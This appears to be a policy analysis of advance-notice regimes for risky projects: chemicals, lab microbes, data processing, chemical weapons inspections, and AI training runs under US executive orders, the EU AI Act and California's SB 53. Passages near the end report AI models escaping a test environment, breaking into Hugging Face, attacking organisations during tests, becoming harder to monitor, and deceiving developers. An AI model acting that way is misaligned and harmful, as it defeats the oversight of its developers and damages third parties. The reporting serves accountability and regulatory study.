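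A cloud company knows from its bills how many chips a customer uses and for how long. With the 16,000 chips in the earlier training example, a developer would need about six months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a report in the first weeks would arrive long before the model was finished. But the company cannot tell from the bills whether the chips are training one model, training several or answering users' questions. To find out, it might have to examine work that its customers expect it to keep private. It also has a financial reason not to investigate customers too thoroughly, since they pay for its services.

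A customer could also split a model's training between cloud companies. If it used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one company and then another 6 × 10²⁵ at a second, the total would exceed 10²⁶, but neither company would have supplied that much. An authority that received reports at a lower threshold could add them together, but it would have to handle many more reports.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a separate duty for American companies. They would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model or acquire a computing cluster above the general thresholds in the 2023 American order. Unlike the Top-Screen, this notice could have reached the bureau before the company had the equipment.

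President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule. The identity checks on foreign cloud customers are based on an earlier order, from January 2021, which he did not revoke at that time.

Some researchers have proposed a register of chips, in which manufacturers and resellers would record each change of owner. Officials could then compare sales with notices, as DHS did with the EPA's list. A company that had bought 100,000 advanced chips but declared no cluster would stand out. The register would be less reliable if buyers used shell companies or smuggled chips, and it would not show who was renting the chips.

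Electricity use provides another check. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use on average. A developer can hardly hide that demand from the company that supplies the power. But the company can tell from it only that a large data centre exists, not what its owner does there.

### Penalties and the chance of discovery

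A simple calculation shows how penalties and detection work together. All the figures are illustrative except the maximum fine of $25,000 a day, which comes from the chemical security programme. Suppose a company saves $40,000 a year by not filing, mainly because it avoids paying for security, and officials discover 5% of such companies each year. If the company cares only about money, it will file when:

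chance of discovery × penalty > saving from not filing

The penalty must therefore exceed $40,000 ÷ 0.05 = $800,000. At $25,000 a day, a fine would reach that amount after 32 days. But DHS could impose the fine only on a site that had violated an earlier order. A company that filed as soon as it received the order would pay no fine, however long it had avoided the duty.

| Penalty for a company discovered after one year | Amount | Expected cost at 5% | Cheaper choice |
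|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine only after it disobeys an order, and it obeys | $0 | $0 | Not filing |
| Fixed fine | $100,000 | $5,000 | Not filing |
| $25,000 for every day since the form was due | $9.1 million | About $456,000 | Filing |
| The same daily fine, but the company can pay only $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 | Filing, by $10,000 |

Under the rule in the top row, discovering more companies would not strengthen the deterrent, because the expected fine would still be zero. Starting the fine on the day the form was due has a much larger effect, but a company that realises it is two months late may then decide to stay hidden. A much lower fine for companies that come forward before officials find them would reduce that problem.

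Fines also deter less when a company cannot pay them. The West company had only $1 million of insurance and filed for bankruptcy after an explosion that caused about $230 million in insurance-related losses. For a small business handling something very dangerous, a higher chance of discovery may be a stronger deterrent than a fine it could not pay.

Large AI developers can face much larger fines under the EU's AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which at a 5% chance of discovery is an expected cost of €15 million. This expected cost is far more than the cost of filling in the form, but perhaps less than the developer would save by avoiding the safety duties that come with notifying. The chance of discovery may be well above 5%, because few companies can train such models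 and their purchases attract attention.

These sums would not influence a company that had never heard of the duty, as may have been the case at West. Such a company needs somebody to tell it that a form is due. DHS's letters in 2013 prompted more than 1,000 forms.

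## What authorities do with the notices they receive

Officials may never read a notice, even if it is complete and honest. Whether they do depends partly on what the law lets the builder do while officials stay silent, and partly on how many other notices they must handle. American law on new chemicals gives the best evidence about silence, because in 2016 Congress reversed the legal effect of silence but kept the same notice and 90-day review period. Europe's abandoned system for registering data processing gives the best evidence about the number of notices.

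### Five legal effects of a notice

| Legal effect | If officials do nothing | What officials must do to stop the project | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing only | The builder proceeds at once | Use a separate power | Most notices under the EU's 1995 data protection directive |
| Right to ask questions | The builder proceeds, but must answer if asked | Get the answers, then use a power to stop | Low-risk work with modified microbes in the EU |
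| Standstill | The builder waits for a fixed time, then proceeds | Act before the time runs out, often in court | American merger control |
| Silent approval | The builder waits, then has permission | Refuse before the deadline | American plants for Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Required decision | The builder may not proceed | Nothing | American new chemicals since 2016 |

A standstill gives officials time but no new way to stop the project. For example, American antitrust agencies that object to a merger usually have to persuade a court to block it. Under silent approval, the authority can refuse on its own, but if it misses the deadline, the project is approved automatically.

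The arrangement in the last row, where the law requires a decision, also changes who suffers when an office has too few staff. A neglected notice holds up the company, which knows how long it has waited and can complain to its senator. Under the other arrangements, a neglected notice lets a risky project go ahead, and the people at risk may never learn of it.

### Microbes in the laboratory

The European Union directive on contained use combines most of these effects. A laboratory that wants to work with genetically modified micro-organisms first assesses the risk and assigns the work to class 1 (no or negligible risk), 2 (low), 3 (moderate) or 4 (high). If the laboratory is unsure which class applies, it must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies weaker ones.

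Suppose a laboratory files its notice on 1 March 2027.

| Work | Earliest lawful start |
|---|---|
| Class 1, first use of the premises | 1 March, once it has filed |
| Class 1, later projects | Any time, without a notice |
| Class 2, premises already cleared for class 2 or higher | 1 March, once it has filed |
| Class 2, other premises | 15 April, unless the authority objects, or earlier if it agrees |
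| Class 3 or 4, premises already cleared for that class | When the authority consents; its decision is due by 15 April |
| Class 3 or 4, other premises | When the authority consents; its decision is due by 30 May |

For later class 1 projects, the laboratory only has to keep a record of its risk assessment and show it to the authority on request. A class 2 laboratory that could start at once may still ask for a formal decision, which the authority must give within 45 days. A cautious university might want one before buying equipment.

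The deadlines for classes 3 and 4 apply only to the authority. If officials have not answered by 30 May, they are late, but the laboratory still may not begin the work.

The directive also pauses the waiting period until the authority receives any information it has requested. If officials ask a class 2 laboratory in new premises for information on 20 March and it replies on 19 April, the 45 days end on 15 May instead of 15 April. Quebec's biometric law has no such rule, which is why Metro's promise to wait mattered so much. Under the directive, the authority can also make the laboratory change its safety measures or its class, and can suspend work already under way.

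Even when work may start immediately, the directive requires officials to examine the notice, including whether the information is accurate and the risk assessment is correct. The American rule for Schedule 1 plants has no such requirement.

Few projects fall into the top classes. Austrian laboratories submitted 217 new notices for work with modified micro-organisms between June 2009 and June 2014. Six were for class 3 and none for class 4, so fewer than 3% needed consent because of their class. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, describes a similar pattern across the member states in those years.

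Authorities still have trouble when the number of notices jumps. According to the European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023), Slovenia's notices almost doubled between 2019 and 2021, partly because many institutes began research on the virus that causes Covid-19. The extra work and the national scientific committee's slow procedures delayed processing. In Austria, one notice about using microwaves to make laboratory waste safe took a lot of time because officials had to assess an unfamiliar technology before they could approve it.

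Inspection rates varied even more, from 6% of premises in some countries to all of them in others. Some countries found that checking low-risk laboratories by video gave inspectors more time to inspect dangerous work. Irish inspectors found work that nobody had notified to the authority. No country reported an accident, which the directive defines as a significant and unintended release that could endanger people or the environment. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the work was low-risk and the countries were reporting on themselves.

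Finland asked the European Commission to reconsider the notice for new premises, at least for class 1, because research groups and small companies move often. The request makes sense, since officials who process forms about harmless bacteria in new buildings have less time for class 3 work. But if class 1 laboratories filed nothing, the authority would not know where they were and could not easily check whether they had chosen the right class.

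### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company could start making a new chemical 90 days after giving notice, unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for the EPA to make a finding on the chemical's risk. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must generally refund the company's fee, but the company still may not start production.

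Before the change, the EPA made a formal finding on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from review, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, told a Senate committee that officials sometimes dropped a chemical because they were reasonably confident it was safe. At other times, the 90 days ran out before they could act.

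The EPA can restrict a chemical in two main ways. A consent order binds the company that filed the notice, for example by limiting how much of the chemical it makes or requiring tests. A "significant new use rule" requires any company to file a new notice before using the chemical in ways the rule lists.

The EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 standard notices since 1979. The agency issued 1,729 consent orders and 1,557 new-use rules for chemicals without an order, together equal to 8% of the notices. Companies withdrew another 5% when the EPA was about to act. But the agency had become stricter well before Congress changed the law, so the last three full years before the change are a fairer comparison.

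| | Fiscal years 2013 to 2015 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA does nothing for 90 days | The company may start | The company must keep waiting |
| Cases ending in restrictions | About 26% | 45% |
| Cases the company withdrew | About 9% | 21% |
| Standard notices a year | 628 | 233 (fiscal years 2017 to 2024) |

The percentages for the two periods are not exactly comparable. The earlier ones compare the orders, rules and withdrawals in those years with the notices received in the same years, although some of those actions concerned older notices. The later ones cover completed cases and include notices about microbes and new uses of known chemicals. They also count a chemical as unrestricted if the EPA found it unlikely to be harmful but still issued a new-use rule. The true increase in restrictions may therefore be larger than the table shows.

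The 2016 law does not fully explain the increase, because results varied greatly from year to year under the same text. How strictly officials decide also depends a good deal on who is in charge. Figures in GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) show that the EPA restricted or held back 88% of the new chemicals it decided on in 2017, but only 18% in 2019. Chemicals made in small amounts can qualify for an exemption from the full notice, and the EPA refused no such exemptions in fiscal year 2019 but 119 in fiscal year 2022.

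### A queue of two years

The GAO figures also show how quickly the EPA fell behind on chemicals. They show no comparable delay for commercial microbes, which have the same 90-day limit but go through a separate review.

| Year the EPA finished the review | New chemicals finished within 90 days | Microbes finished within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, from 22 June | 66% | 62% |
| 2017 | 7% | 93% |
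| 2018 | 3% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 97% |
| 2022, to 16 May | 0% | 65% |

In those years, the EPA decided 159 microbe notices and cleared 158 of them without restrictions. Quick approval may mean that most of these microbes were familiar and safe, or that reviewers did not look very hard. The figures don't show which is true, but they do show that an authority can be required to make a decision and still make it quickly.

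The EPA's queue for chemicals grew in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when it received 666 valid notices, including those for microbes and new uses, and completed 476. In 2024 it completed slightly more than it received. On 1 April 2025 it still had 427 open cases, about two years' work at the 2024 rate.

In 136 of the 427 cases, the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order, so not all of that delay was the agency's. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page by the chemical industry's main trade group, reports that 453 new chemicals were under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. The council describes all the late cases as pending at the EPA, but if the proportion waiting for companies was the same as a year earlier, it was almost a third of the open cases.

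The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, puts the total for all types of submission, including exemption applications, at 571 on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. The firm expected the EPA to keep missing its deadlines for the rest of the year.

The EPA blames a lack of staff and money. It estimated in 2021 that its chemicals office needed 374 people. A year later the office had 262, including 19 toxicologists, and these people also review chemicals already on the market. It had hired 26 people in the previous year and lost 23. GAO agreed that the office was short of staff but also faulted the EPA's planning, noting that the agency had not yet used a special power to hire scientists. The EPA replied that GAO had overstated the importance of planning.

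According to Freedhoff, the office had grown to about 360 people by January 2025 but had about 40 fewer by March 2026, and a third of the lawyers who supported the EPA's chemical safety work had left. Fees from companies can cover up to a quarter of the cost of running the law. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA's authority to charge these fees was due to end in September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December.

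Companies now send far fewer notices, which the American Chemistry Council links to uncertainty about review times. Higher fees may also explain part of the fall. Standard notices fell from 371 in fiscal year 2018 to 178 in 2019, just after the EPA raised its usual fee from $2,500 to $16,000. Even with fewer notices, the agency did not finish its reviews on time, because the law now required much more work on each one.

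### The complaint about delay

In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers told the auditors they had experienced delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had cost them money. Six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and the auditors did not check every claim. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, reported that in a survey by the American Chemistry Council, 70% of the members who answered said problems with the review had led them to introduce products outside the United States. That survey doesn't show how many products went abroad, or whether they would have been safe.

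The complaint that existing chemicals have an advantage is the most serious of these, because it concerns safety as well as profit. Most chemicals already on the American market have never had a full risk evaluation. If a safer substitute waits two years for a finding, customers keep using the older substance. The EPA's head of chemicals acknowledged in 2022 that the delays had held up new chemicals, and that companies sometimes design new ones to replace riskier ones.

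Industry also objects to the EPA's decisions. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026), the chemist Richard Engler, speaking for a coalition of manufacturers, said that the agency restricts 85% to 90% of new chemicals. His total includes new-use rules, some of which the EPA's own figures leave out. He argued that the EPA restricts a chemical unless its hazard is low for both health and the environment, even when hardly anyone would be exposed to it.

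Freedhoff defended the required finding, arguing that an earlier version of it might have prevented some of the contamination of sites and drinking water that the country later paid to clean up. She also said that the EPA had never had enough resources to meet its deadlines, so the delays are a reason to hire more people rather than to let chemicals through without review. Her first argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which chemicals the EPA would have stopped.

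The two sides disagree less about the speed of reviews than about how much evidence should justify a restriction. Engler told the committee that his coalition did not want "bad decisions faster" and that the EPA might need more than 90 days. He wanted predictable dates, more staff and independent reviewers. Freedhoff supported quicker reviews for chemicals that closely resemble ones the EPA has already examined. The draft bill's standard of evidence would have let the EPA restrict a chemical only if harm was "more likely than not". Senator Alex Padilla objected that the agency could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer.

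Padilla also said the draft would let chemicals onto the market in several cases if the EPA missed a deadline. That would partly restore the silent approval Congress abolished in 2016, when the EPA had fewer staff than a year earlier. Congress postponed the changes as midterm elections approached.

Another advantage of a written finding over silence is that people can challenge it. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two environmental groups sued in August 2026 over the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. Strict decisions can be challenged too. In March 2024, an appeals court threw out nine of the ten orders the EPA issued in fiscal year 2024 to keep chemicals off the market. If the EPA had let 90 days pass without a finding, opponents of a chemical would have had no findings to dispute.

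On this evidence, requiring a finding has made review more thorough but much slower. Sorting the notices by risk, as the European microbe rules do, could reduce the delay. Chemicals are harder to sort, because a company may have little data on a new substance, while a laboratory usually knows what its microbe does. Resemblance to an already reviewed chemical is a reasonable basis for sorting, but resemblance to just any chemical on the market is a poor one, because the EPA has never reviewed most of them.

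### Europe's registers of data processing

The EPA receives a few hundred notices a year. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required notices from almost any organisation with a computer. Before processing personal data automatically, an organisation had to tell the national authority its name, its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data and whether any of it would go abroad. The authority put most of this in a public register.

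The directive let countries exempt harmless processing, or organisations that appointed their own data protection officer, from filing a notice. Countries had to arrange a check before any processing likely to present "specific risks" began, but the drafters expected very few such cases. Nearly everyone else only had to make a simple filing.

In Britain, the register held roughly 400,000 organisations by the mid-2010s. The Information Commissioner's Office, which kept it, had fewer than 500 staff for all its work. If an official had spent one hour on each entry, the task would have taken about 240 people a full year:

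400,000 hours ÷ 1,650 working hours a year ≈ 242 years of work

Checking each notice for five minutes would have taken 20 people a year, and five minutes is hardly enough to find a problem in a form that described purposes in stock phrases such as "staff administration". A citizen could learn from the register that a company held data on its customers, but probably knew that already.

British law also provided for the advance check. An organisation planning a risky kind of processing would have had to wait up to 28 days for the commissioner's opinion. But the check applied only to kinds of processing that ministers specified, and they never specified any, so Britain had registration without advance review.

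The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in May 2018, abolished the general duty to notify. According to recital 89, notification produced administrative and financial burdens but did "not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The recital calls the old duties "indiscriminate" and says that procedures aimed at high-risk processing should replace them.

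Under the new rules, an organisation planning high-risk processing must assess the effects itself and keep the assessment. It must consult the authority only if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the organisation's precautions, a step that Article 36 calls prior consultation. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more if the case is complex. It may pause these periods while it waits for information. It can also forbid the processing, even after missing the deadline.

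Consultations under Article 36 have been rare compared with the old notifications. This is to be expected, since a company must first conclude that its own plan is too risky and that it cannot fix the problem. Most companies in that position would add a safeguard, drop the plan or judge the risk more optimistically. The first two responses would be a success for the law and the third a failure, but the authority receives no notice in any of these cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

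If Quebec had used a trigger like Article 36, Metro could have assessed its own face-scanning system, concluded that discarding innocent customers' face scans made the remaining risk acceptable, and started using it without telling anyone. Europe was right to abolish a register that nobody could read, but it could have kept notice compulsory for a short list of risky functions.

### Declaring thousands of chemical plants and inspecting a few

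The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers far more sites than officials can examine closely, so it requires declarations from all of them, and the OPCW inspects a selection. The OPCW has the right to inspect about 5,000 industrial sites. It met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. At that rate, each site would be visited once every 25 years on average.

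The average hides large differences between the classes of chemicals.

| Class | Planned inspections a year before the pandemic | Planned for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 70 for the three Schedules together |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | |
| Other organic chemicals | 169 | 130 |
| Total | 241 | 200 |

When the OPCW reduced its programme, nearly the whole cut fell on the last class. Plants for Schedule 1 chemicals number fewer than 30 worldwide, so even 11 visits a year would reach each of them every two or three years. By contrast, more than 4,000 of the sites belong to the class of other organic chemicals. At 130 visits a year, about 3% of them get one. If each site had the same chance every year, most would avoid inspection for a decade:

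0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%

Some declared sites are more likely to be inspected than others. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 and organic-chemical sites partly at random, but also considers geography and what it knows about each plant. The treaty limits each country's yearly inspections of these two classes to three plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one for every 50. The limit spreads the burden between countries, but it makes each site's inspection least likely in the countries with the most sites.

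Selection works only if the list is complete when the OPCW chooses from it. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, but only 68 of them had done so on time, according to OPCW (2025).

Inspecting a selection of sites can reveal false declarations that might go unnoticed if officials only read the forms. At an organic-chemicals plant, the team checks that the activities match the declaration and looks in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals. A manager who is hiding something can't be sure of avoiding a visit, though a 3% chance each year is a weak deterrent. But the plant is already running when the inspectors arrive, so at most sites the Convention's inspectors check whether the notice was true without judging whether the plant should have been built.

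### Conditions for real review

| Regime | Volume | Must officials decide? | Can they stop the project? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old EU data registers | About 400,000 entries in Britain alone | Only for risky processing, if the country defined any | Yes | An entry in a register |
| Quebec biometric banks | About 100 notices a year | No | Yes | Few formal orders, after very unequal delays |
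| EU contained use | Mostly class 1 and 2 notices | For classes 3 and 4 | Yes | Consent for the riskiest work |
| US new chemicals since 2016 | 434 notices and exemption requests in fiscal year 2024 | Yes | Yes | A decision, usually late |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 5,000 sites open to inspection | No | No, only the state can | A yearly inspection of about 4% |

An authority that receives few notices can review them properly, but it won't necessarily do so. Quebec's regulator receives few enough to read, but it has no deadline for deciding and took almost four years to stop Transcontinental. A duty to decide might have prevented that delay, or it might only have moved the wait to before the launch, where it would have harmed the company instead of its employees.

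Requiring an authority to decide on notices seems to matter most when it also has enough experts. The American chemical security programme, which had to approve sites' security plans, fell years behind because it had too few experts, and the EPA's queue has the same cause. Requiring decisions without hiring more toxicologists protects the public from notices going unread, but it also gives companies a good argument for bringing back silent approval.

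The power to stop a project is useful only when the other conditions are also met. Throughout the years of general registration, European data authorities could forbid unlawful processing, but the register did little to help them decide which of several hundred thousand organisations to look at.

These regimes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature causes better review. The 2016 change in American law is stronger evidence, because the EPA received the same kind of notice before and after it, but the strictness of the officials changed along with the law. This evidence is available only because the EPA publishes its open cases, the stage each has reached and the number of decisions of each type. Quebec's regulator gives no such breakdown for biometric notices, although it handles only about 100 files a year and publishing one would take little work.

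## What notices about AI models have led to

From January 2024 to January 2025, American AI companies had to report large training runs, including planned ones, to the US government. The government has published almost nothing about the reports, so it is hard to tell what the duty achieved, but its end after about a year shows how easily such a duty can be dropped.

### Reports to the Commerce Department

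In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023). With no AI statute to enforce, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024.

The duty covered companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. A company had to describe any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training from attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The tests' subjects included biological weapons, software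 flaws and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order did not say how far in advance companies had to report or require them to wait after reporting, and it gave the department no power to refuse a training run. It also left some doubt about when reports were due. Companies had to report "planned" activities, but until the department wrote its own definition, the threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could have argued that a model it had not yet trained did not meet the threshold. The order's references to plans and intent make that argument weak, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

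A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also criticised the order's legal basis. It describes the order as driven by concern about broader "societal harms", such as discrimination and lost jobs, although the reporting section relied on a Cold War defence law. That objection applies more to the order as a whole than to the reporting section, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review the mandate would be enforceable. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order ended.

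In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful AI systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey later that year. Neither appears to have published how many companies responded, what they disclosed or whether any official asked a company to change its plans. Companies probably filed few reports. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found only two publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025, three months after the order ended, so most of the reports due under the model threshold would have concerned training that companies had not finished.

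The bureau's September 2024 proposal would have required companies to give notice each quarter of training planned within the next six months. After each notice, the bureau would have sent the company questions about the training, the security of the weights and the test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. For the next seven quarters, the company would have had to report any further activity or confirm that there was none. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report.

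Under quarterly reporting, a company could have decided on a run just after one reporting date and finished it before the next, since a cluster of 100,000 chips can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Most companies plan such runs much further ahead, and the six-month window would have covered those plans.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack, a legal database. The bureau never finalized its proposal. The AI reports depended on a president's order, so another president could end them. Congress wrote the EPA's duty to decide on new chemicals into a statute, and that duty has lasted through changes of president.

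In June 2026 Trump signed an AI order that asks companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Sharing is voluntary, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or clearance. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, argues in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* that the order still goes further than Biden's, which did not encourage companies to hand over the models themselves. The government can learn more from a model than from a form, but it receives the model only after training is over.

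### After a notice reaches Brussels

The EU's duty to notify comes from legislation and brings heavier duties, but a notice doesn't delay training. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips, as in the earlier example, and has signed the EU's code of practice. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show they comply with the Act.

| Date | What happens |
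|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company estimates its training compute |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the European Commission |
| 20 March | Training starts, whether or not the Commission has replied |
| 12 April | Under the code, the company's safety framework is due, four weeks after the notice |
| 28 May | Training ends |
| 1 September | The company releases the model and, under the code, gives the Commission a report on its safety |

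The Commission has no deadline for answering. If a company objects to the classification, Article 52 does not treat a delay as acceptance of the objection. The safety duties apply while the company waits, so a delay hurts only companies that object.

Designation has the same effect as a notice, because it puts the model in the class without forbidding anything. The Commission decides using criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, the compute used to train it and its number of users. The Commission can refine these criteria, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had made that task a lower priority for the year. If a company asks for reassessment and the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months to ask again.

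The safety duties matter more to a company than the notice itself. As the law firm Steptoe explains, a developer that follows the code of practice must adopt a framework for managing systemic risks and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Before release, the developer must prepare a report on the model's risks and safeguards, which also goes to the AI Office. A company may comply without following the code, but it must still meet the Act's duties.

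Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release. But the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall concern a model's availability on the market. An order to reduce a serious risk might affect training in an extreme case, though the Commission has not publicly tried to use such an order that way.

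The drafters had a more modest purpose for the notice. According to Recital 112, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the information is valuable because it helps the AI Office anticipate which models will reach the market. Early notice gives officials time to find testers for a model that may be good at biology, for example, which is useful even if they have no power to refuse the model.

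### An unpublished count

The Commission does not appear to have published how many notices it has received, how many objections it has accepted or rejected, or how many models it has designated. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep the list up to date, but no list appears to be public sixteen months after the duty to notify began.

Outsiders can make only a rough guess at what the list should contain. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and more have appeared since. Some of their developers may not offer them in the EU, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, but a signature does not show whether a company has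 notified the Commission about a particular model.

The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. That is a good reason to leave out a model still in training, since its name and date might help a competitor, but a poor reason to leave out a model that anyone can already use. Researchers could compare a list of released models with their own estimates of training compute and point out any missing models, much as American officials compared their chemical filings with another agency's records.

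The lack of a list also makes simpler questions hard to answer. After a series of incidents with AI agents (models that can carry out tasks by themselves), reporters asked the Commission which versions were available in the EU. The Commission declined to say, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Officials may well have had the answer in their files.

### The AI Office's first four months

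When the AI Office began enforcement, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is a tenth of the number the EPA thought it needed for chemicals, though the AI Office has far fewer developers to watch. The 60-member scientific panel supports the office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Either could alert the office to a model for which no one has filed a notice.

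On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The notices may have helped the office know whom to ask, although it could have named the largest developers without them.

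The requests went well beyond what an Article 52 notice contains. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news service Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers got no safety questions because they had already been talking to the Commission.

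The Commission's most serious inquiry followed security breaches by two companies' AI models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Commission asked both companies about the breaches, including whether organisations in the EU had been affected. It later sent more questions, which according to Uuk covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

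By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening formal proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found either company at fault. Under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Commission can investigate before it opens proceedings, and it must let a developer respond in writing to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine.

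Nobody has publicly linked any of these steps to the contents of an Article 52 notice. The known inquiries started from public breaches, missing documents and the date the powers began. Officials may still have used the notices in private conversations with developers.

The Commission may also learn about a model before it can police what the developer does with it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disputed the point in October. The Act generally exempts testing before release, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's view that a model's life cycle begins with pre-training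 supports that argument, though it does not bind a court. If the developers' reading prevails, a company could have to give notice before training even though most of its safety duties would not apply until release.

Critics in Brussels think the office has moved too slowly. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk also cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people. Four months is a short time for a new authority, and three weeks from its first day to its first formal requests was not slow. The office's long silence about the list is harder to excuse, since publishing it requires no investigation.

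### California, New York and South Korea

Three other laws use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. None requires a company to announce a training run.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a frontier AI model or started to, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model no later than its release. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This summary is the law's closest equivalent to early notice, because it can cover a model months before the public sees it.

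The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, without hurting or deceiving anyone, would seem to fall outside it. However, OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. California must publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports in 2027, so nobody outside the office can yet judge what it does with them.

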